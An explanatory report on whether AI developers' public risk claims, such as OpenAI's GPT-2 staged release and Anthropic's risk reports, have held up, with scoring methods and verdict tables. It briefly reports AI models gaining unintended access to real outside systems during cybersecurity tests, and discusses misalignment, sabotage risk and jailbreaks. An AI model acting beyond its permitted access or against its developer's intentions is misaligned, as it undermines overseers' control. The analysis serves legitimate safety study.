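# How AI developers' past predictions about their models' risks have held up

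## What developers claim about risk, and how such claims can be scored

AI developers, the companies that build and release large AI models, are also the main source of public statements about how dangerous those models are. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI set an early example in 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Most leading developers now publish something about the risks of each new model. A risk claim is a developer's public statement, whether a warning or a reassurance, about the likelihood or severity of harm from its own model.

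By late 2026, many of these claims can be compared with events. The comparison can show whether developers' errors tend towards optimism (they put the risk too low, or trusted their safeguards too much), towards pessimism (they put the risk too high, or expected it too early), or neither. A tendency either way would be a reason to suspect self-deception, which is holding a false belief because one's wishes or interests distorted how one handled the evidence. The comparison first requires a definition of when a developer was wrong, which is harder to settle than it seems.

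### System cards and safety frameworks

Most risk claims appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models to report tests, risks and safeguards. System cards developed from model cards, which were short sheets of facts about a trained model, such as its intended use and the data behind its test results. The system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models runs to 124 pages. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues from eight release documents that system cards now amount to public arguments for deploying a model, even though the companies keep much of the decisive evidence private. Samadi also worries about labels such as the "medium" overall risk rating that OpenAI gave GPT-4o. OpenAI chose that rating because the model scored medium for persuasion and lower elsewhere, and a reader may well remember the rating but forget what OpenAI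 tested.

In a system card, the developer applies rules it set in advance in its safety framework, a company policy that names dangerous capabilities and commits the company to test for them and respond if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares these policies. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first framework appeared in September 2023, sixteen companies promised one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its protections. OpenAI has two. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases such a model. A "Critical" capability opens an unprecedented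 route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

The law has begun to build on these documents. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, so a developer that follows the code can always report that its model has not reached some tier. Anthropic has also added periodic risk reports, in which it argues the case for several models at once. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long.

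### Five kinds of claim

The claims in these documents, and in the statements that developers make elsewhere, fall into five kinds.

- A *misuse forecast* is a claim that people will use a model for a named harmful purpose. Anthropic made a weak one in the filing for its planned sale of shares: as NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* recounts, the company warned that bad actors could use its models to help develop chemical and biological weapons.
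- A *threshold decision* is a developer's ruling that a model has, has not, or may have reached a dangerous level of capability defined in its framework. Google DeepMind ruled that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of its "Critical Capability Levels".
- A *precautionary decision* is a restriction that a developer imposes because it cannot rule danger out, without thinking the danger likely. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under a stricter tier of protections called ASL-3. It had not determined that the model crossed the relevant threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, but it could not exclude it.
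- A *safeguard claim* is a statement that refusals, filters, monitoring or isolation will prevent a given harm. Meta wrote of its model Muse Spark that several layers of safeguards had brought the chemical and biological risk, probably high without them, down to an acceptable level.
- A *residual risk rating* is a developer's verdict on the risk that remains after safeguards. In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible".

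One document often contains several of these. In the opening summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic makes a threshold decision by treating the model as capable of helping to make known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. It then says the model's cyber safeguards are about as robust as those on an earlier model, and rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low".

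A scorer has to assess threshold decisions and residual risk ratings separately, because a developer can be right about one and wrong about the other. A threshold decision concerns what a model can do, whereas a residual risk rating concerns what is likely to happen in the world. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. If METR is right, Anthropic judged the risk correctly but may have misjudged the threshold.

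### Calibration, the Brier score and signed error

A standard way to grade people who forecast in probabilities is to measure their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives many events a 90% chance is well calibrated if about nine in ten of them happen.

The Brier score reduces a set of forecasts to one number. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all *N* forecasts:

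Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect record scores 0 and a perfectly wrong one scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25. Squaring discards the direction of each miss, so the question of optimism needs a companion figure, the signed error, which is the same average without the square:

Signed error = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)

Let *p* be the probability that a release turns out safe. A positive signed error then means optimism and a negative one pessimism. (If *p* is the probability of harm, the signs swap.)

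Suppose a developer calls five releases safe, with 90% confidence each time, and three of the five claims prove correct. Each correct claim contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each incorrect one contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the average, known as the Brier score, is 0.33. Lower scores are better, and the developer would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time. The signed error is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, an optimistic bias of 30 points. If the developer had said 60% every time, the signed error would have been zero and the Brier score 0.24. The difference of 0.09 between the two Brier scores is the square of the bias. Overconfidence therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the original score, and the rest comes from the difficulty of telling safe releases from unsafe ones.

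But five claims is a small sample. If each claim had exactly a 90% chance of being right, two or more of the five would still fail about 8% of the time, so this record justifies only suspicion. Averages can also make a poor forecaster look good. If a developer gives a 90% chance of going well to a release that goes wrong, and a 10% chance to one that goes well, the two errors cancel and its signed error is zero, but its Brier score is a very poor 0.81.

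### Claims without numbers or dates

Developers publish almost nothing about risk in a form that can be scored arithmetically. The best evidence is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that no provider publishes probability or severity scores for the risks it identifies, or states the risk it will tolerate as a probability multiplied by a severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not say what chance of such harm it would accept. Cohere, a Canadian developer, rates the likelihood and severity of harms in words from "low" to "very high". The chipmaker NVIDIA has a formula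 that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but Stelling and colleagues did not see a connection between it and any actual risk scenario.

No provider commits to a measurable standard for safeguards either, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The study covered frameworks but not system cards, so it would have missed any probability given in a system card. It also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

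Still, the newer documents look much the same in this respect. In the headings of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic grades its claims with phrases such as "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The structure behind these phrases is quantitative. *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a post on LessWrong, explains that Anthropic splits misalignment risk into types and treats each as the product of three terms: the chance that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. Anthropic then rates these terms in words. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure its terms.

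When a risk claim combines several verbal estimates, differences in how readers interpret them can multiply. Suppose one reader takes "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and "likely to be mitigated" to mean that 10% of the harm would remain, while another reads them as 30% and 40%. The first reader expects 0.5% of the possible harm and the second expects 12%, which is 24 times as much. Each could later judge whether the claim held up according to their own interpretation.

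Developers have some excuse for not giving precise probabilities. Engineers can estimate the risk of a nuclear accident because they know roughly how often pumps and valves fail and can trace the sequences of failures that would damage the core. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that a neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and that its behaviour can change with new training or a new setting. They still recommend estimating the risk of events with little or no history in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. A developer that could not defend a figure of 0.4% might still commit to "between 0.1% and 1%", which would be enough for a rough score.

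Developers' risk claims omit dates as often as they omit probabilities. Anthropic tells investors that its safeguards could "fail to operate as intended", but gives no date by which this should have happened. One failure would confirm the statement, but no period without failures could refute it. A company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to list every danger it can think of, so the list is weak evidence of what its staff expect. Threshold decisions are easier to score because they concern a particular model on a particular date, but their wording can also be vague. Anthropic's 2025 framework set one weapons threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and two honest assessors could disagree about what counts as "significantly".

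### Harm that a warning prevents, and harm that nobody sees

Even a claim with a probability and a date could be impossible to score, because a warning can prevent the harm it predicts. If OpenAI delays a model for fear of misuse and the misuse does not occur, the fear may have been baseless, or the delay may have worked. Similarly, if nobody ever makes a weapon with Claude Opus 4's help, that outcome alone would not show whether the model was not good enough, its ASL-3 protections stopped those who tried, or nobody tried.

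Evidence from settings where the restriction did not apply helps. Another developer may release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, or testers may examine the same model with its safeguards switched off. Neither is a clean experiment, because testers may not do what attackers would, and a model may have abilities that a test fails to bring out. As Samadi notes, OpenAI described its test results in the system card for its reasoning model o1 as a lower bound on the risk, since better prompting or further training might reveal more.

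Scoring can also miss harm that nobody has noticed yet. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had gained access to real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January 2026, found in transcripts that the original search had missed. Someone who scored the company's claims in June would have recorded no incidents.

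According to the LessWrong post, much of Anthropic's case for a low misalignment risk has the form "we have not seen it, and we would expect to see it if it were there". This argument is only as strong as its second claim. thezvi objects that the company failed to notice its models' unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. But Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or worse severity. That result is much stronger evidence than the lack of known cases in early 2026.

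### What a quiet record proves

Even where harm would be impossible to miss, its absence proves less than people tend to assume. Suppose that a developer has released 20 models and none has caused a catastrophe. If every release carried the same independent risk *r*, the chance of 20 quiet releases in a row would be (1 − *r*)²⁰. To find the largest risk that the record leaves open at the usual 95% confidence level, set this chance to 5% and solve:

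*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So a risk of about 14% per release is still compatible with a record without incident. (Dividing 3 by the number of releases gives a close approximation, here 15%.) This figure is an upper limit, and nothing in the record suggests that the risk is anywhere near that high. To bring the limit below 1%, the developer would need 299 releases without incident, and no company has come close to releasing that many frontier models.

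A record of releases without an incident is some evidence about risk. The chance of twenty such releases in a row is 82% if each carries a 1% risk of an incident, and 36% if each carries a 5% risk. Someone who had thought the two risks equally likely should now favour the lower one by about 70 to 30. But the same record is only weak evidence for a risk of 0.1% over 1%, since the chances are 98% and 82%. Ratings such as "low" and "very low" presumably fall somewhere in that range, so twenty releases without an incident are little help in deciding which is right.

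The formula's assumptions are also optimistic. Each new model is usually more capable than the last, so a clean record for older models is weaker evidence about the next one than the formula implies. The upper limit on the risk is higher for harms that may go unnoticed. If observers would detect only half of them, a record of 20 releases without a known case is consistent with a risk of up to about 28% per release.

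### When a false alarm is not an error

A developer can be perfectly calibrated and still raise mostly false alarms, so a precautionary restriction that no disaster ever justified is not necessarily a pessimistic error.

Suppose that restricting a model causes a loss of 1 unit, in lost sales and frustrated users, and that the harm it would prevent causes a loss of 50. If the harm has probability *p*, leaving the model unrestricted causes an average loss of 50*p*, so restricting is better whenever *p* is above 2%. A developer that correctly estimates the probability at 5% should therefore restrict the model. In 95% of such cases there will be no harm to prevent, and critics will say that the company raised a false alarm. Yet over a hundred such decisions, the restrictions would cause a loss of 100 units, while leaving the models unrestricted would cause a loss of 250 on average. If restriction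 prevented only half the harm, the threshold would rise to 4%, and the developer would still be right to restrict at 5%.

This reasoning could excuse any false alarm. A developer can truthfully say "we cannot rule it out" whether the probability of danger is 5% or 0.01%, but if the harm would be 50 times as bad as the restriction, only the 5% probability justifies restricting the model. In principle, a long run of alarms would provide a check. If each alarm had a 5% chance of being real, the chance of 59 false alarms in a row would be less than 5%. But developers have made far fewer than 59 precautionary decisions about comparable dangers, and restricting a model makes it harder to find out whether the danger was real. A fairer test of a single decision is whether the evidence available at the time made the danger a realistic possibility.

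### A scheme for scoring risk claims

Brier scores therefore cannot be calculated for most of what developers have said. A coarser scheme can still make the judgements fair, provided that it records the same six entries for every claim.

| Entry | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| Exact words | The developer's own wording, with any hedge it contains |
| Date | The day of publication, and the model in question |
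| Horizon | The period that the claim covers |
| Outcome | What happened in that period, so far as anyone knows |
| Verdict | Borne out, partly borne out, not borne out, or cannot be resolved |
| Direction of error | Optimistic, pessimistic, or none |

A small hedge can change what would count against a claim. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes, "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." If an outsider produced such a jailbreak a month later, this statement would still be true because it concerns only the company's own search up to 22 September 2026, whereas "There is no critical-severity jailbreak" would have been false. A scorer should judge the claim as Anthropic wrote it, and may add that it rules out little.

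Dates matter because developers revise their thresholds. thezvi observes that Anthropic now defines the danger from novel biological weapons only by whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, which is narrower than its earlier definition. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its model Astra had neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI put specific capability thresholds into a draft framework and removed them from the final version of August 2025, a month after it had released Grok 4, a model that exceeded the draft's levels on cyber tests. A threshold decision should therefore be judged by the definition in force on the day it was made. Any later change of definition should be considered separately, though it is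 sometimes more informative than the decision itself.

If a developer gives no time horizon for a claim about a particular model, it makes sense to score the claim over the period until the developer withdraws or replaces it. For instance, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, so the "very low" rating is scored until that date. An open-ended forecast about misuse is scored up to the present, with a note of how long it has had to come true.

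"Partly borne out" applies to a claim that held in part or in a weaker form, such as a predicted misuse that occurred years late or on a much smaller scale than the developer feared. "Cannot be resolved" covers wording too loose to test, outcomes that nobody could observe, and harms that a restriction may have prevented. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold falls in this second category for now, because calling it "plausible" that the models had crossed the threshold does not establish that they had. If later evidence showed that they had, the error would be optimistic. Even if no harm follows, a precautionary decision counts as a pessimistic error only if the evidence at the time already ruled out the danger.

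Many claims will end up unresolved, and leaving them out would distort the score. A claim that a model is safe usually resolves when it fails, because failures make news and uneventful months do not. An open-ended warning usually resolves when it comes true, because it has no deadline after which it is clearly wrong. Scoring only the resolved claims would therefore make developers look too optimistic in their reassurances and well justified in their warnings, regardless of how good their judgement is.

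## The misuse fears behind GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is the oldest claim in the record and one of the easier ones to check, because the company restricted the model for nine months and then let anyone download it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the blog post that announced GPT-2 on 14 February, described a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for a page or more. But it produced a reasonable sample only about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

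OpenAI wrote that it could "imagine" people using such models for four malicious purposes:

- generating misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, which is the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money.

OpenAI attached no probability, date or scale to its four misuse forecasts. As a precaution against these misuses, it withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released only a version with 124 million parameters. It called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but argued that withholding it would initially limit how many organisations could publish a copy, and would give AI researchers time to discuss what to do about such systems.

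### Who said "too dangerous to release"?

The words "too dangerous" were in the press a day after OpenAI's announcement, which does not contain them. Cockburn (2019) attributed the phrase to OpenAI in the headline of an article for The Independent, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, but went on to describe a milder concern, that people could misuse the software. The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?* opened with a similar phrase without quoting anyone at OpenAI who had used it. It remains unclear who first used the phrase "too dangerous".

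The Week quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, as saying that the company was "not sounding the alarm" yet, but that this might change after two or three more years of progress. Clark was therefore warning of serious danger from later models, while the headlines attributed it to GPT-2. The headlines had some basis, since AI researchers normally published their models and OpenAI's refusal to do so implied that this one was unusually risky. Still, this report should judge OpenAI on the claim it made, which was much weaker than the one people attributed to it.

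### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, pausing between them to study the effects. It called this approach staged release.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters of the version released | Main evidence and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI feared misuse of the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Less risky than the full model, and many others could already build an equivalent |
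| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2; readers found its text almost as credible as newspaper articles; detectors were too weak |
| November | 1.5 billion | Little gain in credibility over the August version; no strong evidence of misuse; a detector with about 95% accuracy |

Not all of the August evidence favoured release. In the post that released a model twice the size of the previous one, OpenAI said the research on readers had made it more cautious about releasing language models in general. Replication was a better reason to go ahead, because withholding a model protects people only while nobody else publishes an equivalent. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet released a full-sized copy.

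Other researchers soon built models similar to GPT-2. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's full report on the episode, describe a student in Munich who planned to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. By November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2, and Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. Since OpenAI had little left to gain by withholding the model, the November release is weak evidence that it had come to think the model harmless.

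### How credible readers found GPT-2's text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain ran the surveys that OpenAI relied on. In the results OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. But a person had selected the GPT-2 samples, to imitate how a disinformation campaign might work. The 72% therefore applies to GPT-2's output after human selection, and an operation that needs a person to select articles saves less labour than a fully automated one.

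The follow-up survey, in October 2019, no longer used an editor. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a New York Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and similar stray text. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined these ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

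The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The 0.19 difference between the last two was not statistically significant. OpenAI said that this small increase made it more inclined to release the full model.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Once a 774-million-parameter model is public, what matters is how much harm the next one adds. But in the survey, the larger gain in credibility, 0.65 points, came with the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had already released in August. The difference between that model and the full one was not statistically significant with 200 readers per model, but this does not prove them equal, and Kreps and McCain expected a larger sample to separate them. The full model's best stories were also somewhat better, with 19 of its 200 readers giving top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for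 the smaller model. A propagandist can discard bad drafts, so the quality of a model's best work may matter more than its average.

The readers were fairly easy to convince, although one noticed that a story from the 355-million-parameter model described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several people suspected "fake news", but nobody suggested that a machine had written the stories. The surveys measured whether a story seemed credible, so they could not show whether fake stories would spread or change anyone's mind.

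### Extremist propaganda and the detection problem

A second group of partners tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism collected white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist texts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection, training it further on those texts alone. They then gave each copy the opening "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and analysed the vocabulary and topics of the text it generated.

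The copies quickly picked up the language of their sources and mostly kept to their ideology, though the white supremacist copy at one point called for the destruction of Christianity. The study shows that a group with modest technical skill could have produced propaganda with GPT-2. It provides no evidence that any group did, or that machine-written propaganda would have recruited people whom existing propaganda could not.

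Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect. The Middlebury team tried a public detector called GROVER, and its accuracy fell steeply on the output of the fine-tuned copies. OpenAI's own detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, in a test where half the samples came from GPT-2 and half from the web. The same accuracy is less useful on a platform where few posts are machine-written. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written posts but also 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, which OpenAI had said in August was the minimum for a working system, the share would be about 91%.

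OpenAI wrote that 95% accuracy was too low for a detector to work alone, and that platforms would also need human judgement and information about accounts and their behaviour. It did not promise that detection would keep GPT-2 safe, so it made no safeguard claim that could have failed.

### What OpenAI could see of misuse

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding depends on how OpenAI looked for misuse. Solaiman and colleagues divided possible attackers into three tiers: unskilled people with few resources, moderately skilled programmers who might build a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones. OpenAI monitored the first two tiers through public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns.

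OpenAI's monitoring found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing. A small number announced explicit plans, but the monitoring found no code or documentation for carrying them out. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, so the warning may have created much of the interest it detected. Within nine months of that announcement, OpenAI's report acknowledged that the company had been too pessimistic, concluding that threats from the lower tiers were "not as immediate as we previously thought".

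Their method revealed almost nothing about the third tier. State-sponsored groups had the most resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2 and the least reason to discuss it in public. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to fighting such groups, and it knew several governments had experimented with the model. It could also observe misuse of only the smaller versions, because the full model was not yet public. The November finding therefore could not show whether the February fear about the full model was justified.

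The better test of these fears began when the restriction ended, and observers who have since looked back agree on the result. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, gives the impact of the full release as "nothing". Clark concluded in 2024 that all four kinds of misuse did arrive, but mostly much later and through much stronger models. Both are informed judgements, but neither includes a count of incidents. Some misuse of GPT-2 surely went unnoticed, because readers rarely suspected a machine, but a wave large enough to justify the original fear would have been much harder to miss.

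### Needless alarm, publicity or a sound experiment

Critics attacked the decision within days. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote on 15 February that language-processing academics had reacted largely negatively, claiming that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to generate hype. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, supports the suspicion about hype by reporting that OpenAI gave selected news outlets access to a demonstration while it kept the model from researchers.

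OpenAI had also chosen its published samples by hand, as it admitted in a footnote. But it listed the model's failures, said in print that it was unsure about its decision, and spent nine months on surveys and detectors. Its policy director also played down the danger. A company that wanted only to impress people would have had little reason to do these things. Nothing in the record rules out publicity as one of several motives. A mixed motive would not make the forecast false, but it would be a reason to check it more carefully.

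Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, defends it as a sensible response to uncertainty. According to Nolan, Brundage argues that OpenAI released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step, and that many security experts thanked it for its caution. thezvi similarly thinks the concerns look silly only in hindsight, because GPT-2 was a large advance, nobody knew what people would do with it, and critics were demanding that OpenAI immediately publish something it could never take back.

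He goes too far, however, in saying that staged release let OpenAI test the danger while it could still turn the model off. OpenAI published the weights (the trained parameters) at every stage. It could have stopped before the next size, but it could not recall a version that people had already downloaded. Staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased versions secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer first offered access to a hosted version.

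Clark's assessment is the most useful because he helped make the forecast and later criticised it. In June 2024, by then at Anthropic, he published an essay on what OpenAI had got right and wrong. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes its central passage. Clark thought that misuse forecasts based on a good understanding of the technology would eventually come true, but that he and his colleagues had "a poor record" of predicting the timing, scale and severity of misuse.

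He traced the error partly to the team's having asked what an evil OpenAI would do with GPT-2, when very few organisations had OpenAI's skills. Others could misuse the model only once the tools became easy to use. He also thought the team had done too few experiments to support its list. It had tested synthetic news on readers, for instance, but had done nothing comparable for impersonation.

Clark suspected that OpenAI's caution had partly backfired, because breaking with the field's habit of openness provoked some researchers into building replicas to prove OpenAI wrong. The Brown group's stated motive is consistent with this. But the Allen Institute for AI and the company Hugging Face also held back large models of their own that year, so OpenAI's example evidently encouraged caution too. Holding back GPT-2 could not have contained the technology for long, because the cost of training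 such a model fell quickly. Clark put it at roughly $50,000 in 2019 and a few hundred dollars five years later. Willison put the later figure at about $20.

### The 2025 dispute over what the caution was for

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI says it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across cognitive tasks) to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. It now expects gradual progress, and concludes that the safest course is to release each system and learn from how people use it. The quotation in thezvi's post has "disproportionate" instead of "outsized", so OpenAI seems to have changed the wording at some point.

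Brundage accused OpenAI of rewriting history. Nolan reports him saying that none of the caution over GPT-2 had depended on expecting a sudden leap, and that the staged release already followed the gradual approach that OpenAI now presents as its correction. He worried most that if OpenAI remembers its past caution as a mistake, it will demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it holds back the next model.

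The documents from 2019 support Brundage on the main point. OpenAI gave fake news, impersonation and spam as its reasons, and didn't mention general intelligence or a sudden leap in its announcement. Clark's recollection also supports Brundage. He remembers that when the team looked at GPT-2, it was thinking of the stronger models OpenAI could build simply by scaling it up. But OpenAI's later account is partly right, because practice was one purpose of the staged release. In February 2019 OpenAI described its worries as the beginnings of concerns that would probably grow, and hoped its experiment would serve as a case study for other researchers.

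Both sides have an interest in their version, since Brundage was defending his own work and OpenAI was defending a policy of frequent releases that its business depends on.

### Verdicts on the GPT-2 claims

These verdicts are about GPT-2 alone. OpenAI said only that it could "imagine" the misuses, so the four forecasts, taken literally, could not be wrong. Its decision to withhold the model implied that a full release might soon lead to misuse on a serious scale, and the table scores that prediction instead.

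| Claim | Verdict for GPT-2 | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| People could use it for misleading news | Not borne out: readers found the text credible, but no major campaign is known | Pessimistic |
| People could use it for impersonation | Cannot be resolved: OpenAI did not test this, and victims might not notice | None |
| People could use it for abusive or faked posts | Not borne out: partners showed that it was feasible, but no large-scale use is known | Pessimistic |
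| People could use it for spam and phishing | Not borne out: OpenAI found talk but no working tools | Pessimistic |
| The full model should be withheld for now | Cannot be resolved: the delay may have prevented some harm | None |
| Withholding would limit who published a copy at first | Partly borne out: no full-sized copy was public by August, but many groups had replicated the model | Slightly optimistic |
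| OpenAI was "not sounding the alarm" yet (Clark) | Borne out | None |
| "No strong evidence of misuse so far" (November) | Borne out as worded, though it rules out little | None |

The decision to withhold the model was not overly pessimistic, because nothing known in February 2019 ruled the danger out. The model wrote more convincingly than any before it, and nobody had yet studied how people would use one like it. But OpenAI had also done little to establish that the danger was likely. A few more months of tests before the announcement, like those its partners later ran, would have either strengthened the case for caution or shown that it was weak.

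OpenAI's forecasts about news, faked posts and spam were all too pessimistic, but they should count as little more than one error because they were not independent. OpenAI made them in the same post, about the same model, and with the same overestimate of the likely attackers.

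## Predicted and actual misuse of language models, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI could monitor misuse of GPT-3 far more closely than misuse of its much smaller predecessor, GPT-2, which people could download. From June 2020 it offered GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the company's own servers, so it could review and limit customers' use and cut off their access. OpenAI described what it had found in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022).

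OpenAI had built its rules and detection systems around the dangers its research had suggested, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a model that writes computer code. It later caught hundreds of people and groups misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of this misuse and had underestimated how common the rest would be.

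OpenAI did not break down the misuse by type, so political disinformation may still have been common. But its detection systems were at first designed to find political content, so the amount of other misuse they found is unlikely to be due to where the company looked.

### Limits on the length of GPT-3's output

OpenAI based one of its early safeguards on the same expectation. In earlier influence operations (covert or deceptive campaigns to sway public opinion), people had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited the length of text GPT-3 would generate. It later ran a pilot study of longer outputs and found that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules.

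The limits on output length could have done little to stop the misuse OpenAI was seeing, such as advertisements for bogus remedies, which don't need to be long. OpenAI came to believe that the greater risk might be short posts that amplify misleading content or increase engagement with it.

OpenAI also said it had recently ended the waiting list for its API because it was more confident in its ability to "effectively detect and respond to misuse". This was an imprecise claim about its safeguards, and later cases of spam would test it.

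### The 2023 forecast on influence operations

The most detailed forecast of political misuse came from Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. Two of the six authors worked on it for OpenAI and the others were at Georgetown University and Stanford University, so it is only partly a developer's claim. They drew on a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021, and considered only text. They predicted seven changes, grouped by who runs the campaigns, how they operate and what they publish:

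- *Actors.* Cheaper propaganda would attract more propagandists, of more kinds. Firms that sell propaganda to clients would become more important.
- *Behaviour.* Campaigns would grow in scale, expensive tactics such as testing messages across platforms would become cheaper, and new tactics would emerge, such as chatbots that work on people one at a time.
- *Content.* Messages would become more persuasive, especially from propagandists who know little of their target's language or culture. They would also be harder to discover, because investigators often catch campaigns by their copied text and a model can word every post differently.

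The paper's overall conclusion was a "high confidence judgment" that language models would be useful for influence operations, though the exact form of that use was unclear. This was a safe conclusion because it had no date or scale, and saving one propagandist a few hours of work would have satisfied it. The seven specific changes are a better test.

Goldstein and colleagues also listed things they could not predict, including when easy-to-use tools for generating text would become publicly available. OpenAI released one such tool, ChatGPT, in November 2022, before the paper appeared in January 2023.

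A successful propaganda campaign, in their account, needs a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that comes to believe it. A propagandist with access to a capable model can still fail to reach or persuade an audience, so attempts, audiences reached and opinions changed should be scored separately.

### Propagandists who used ChatGPT and Claude

Attempts at misuse are easy to find. OpenAI has published reports on misuse of its models since early 2024, and Anthropic publishes similar ones. The longest recent list is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes nine influence operations among the misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

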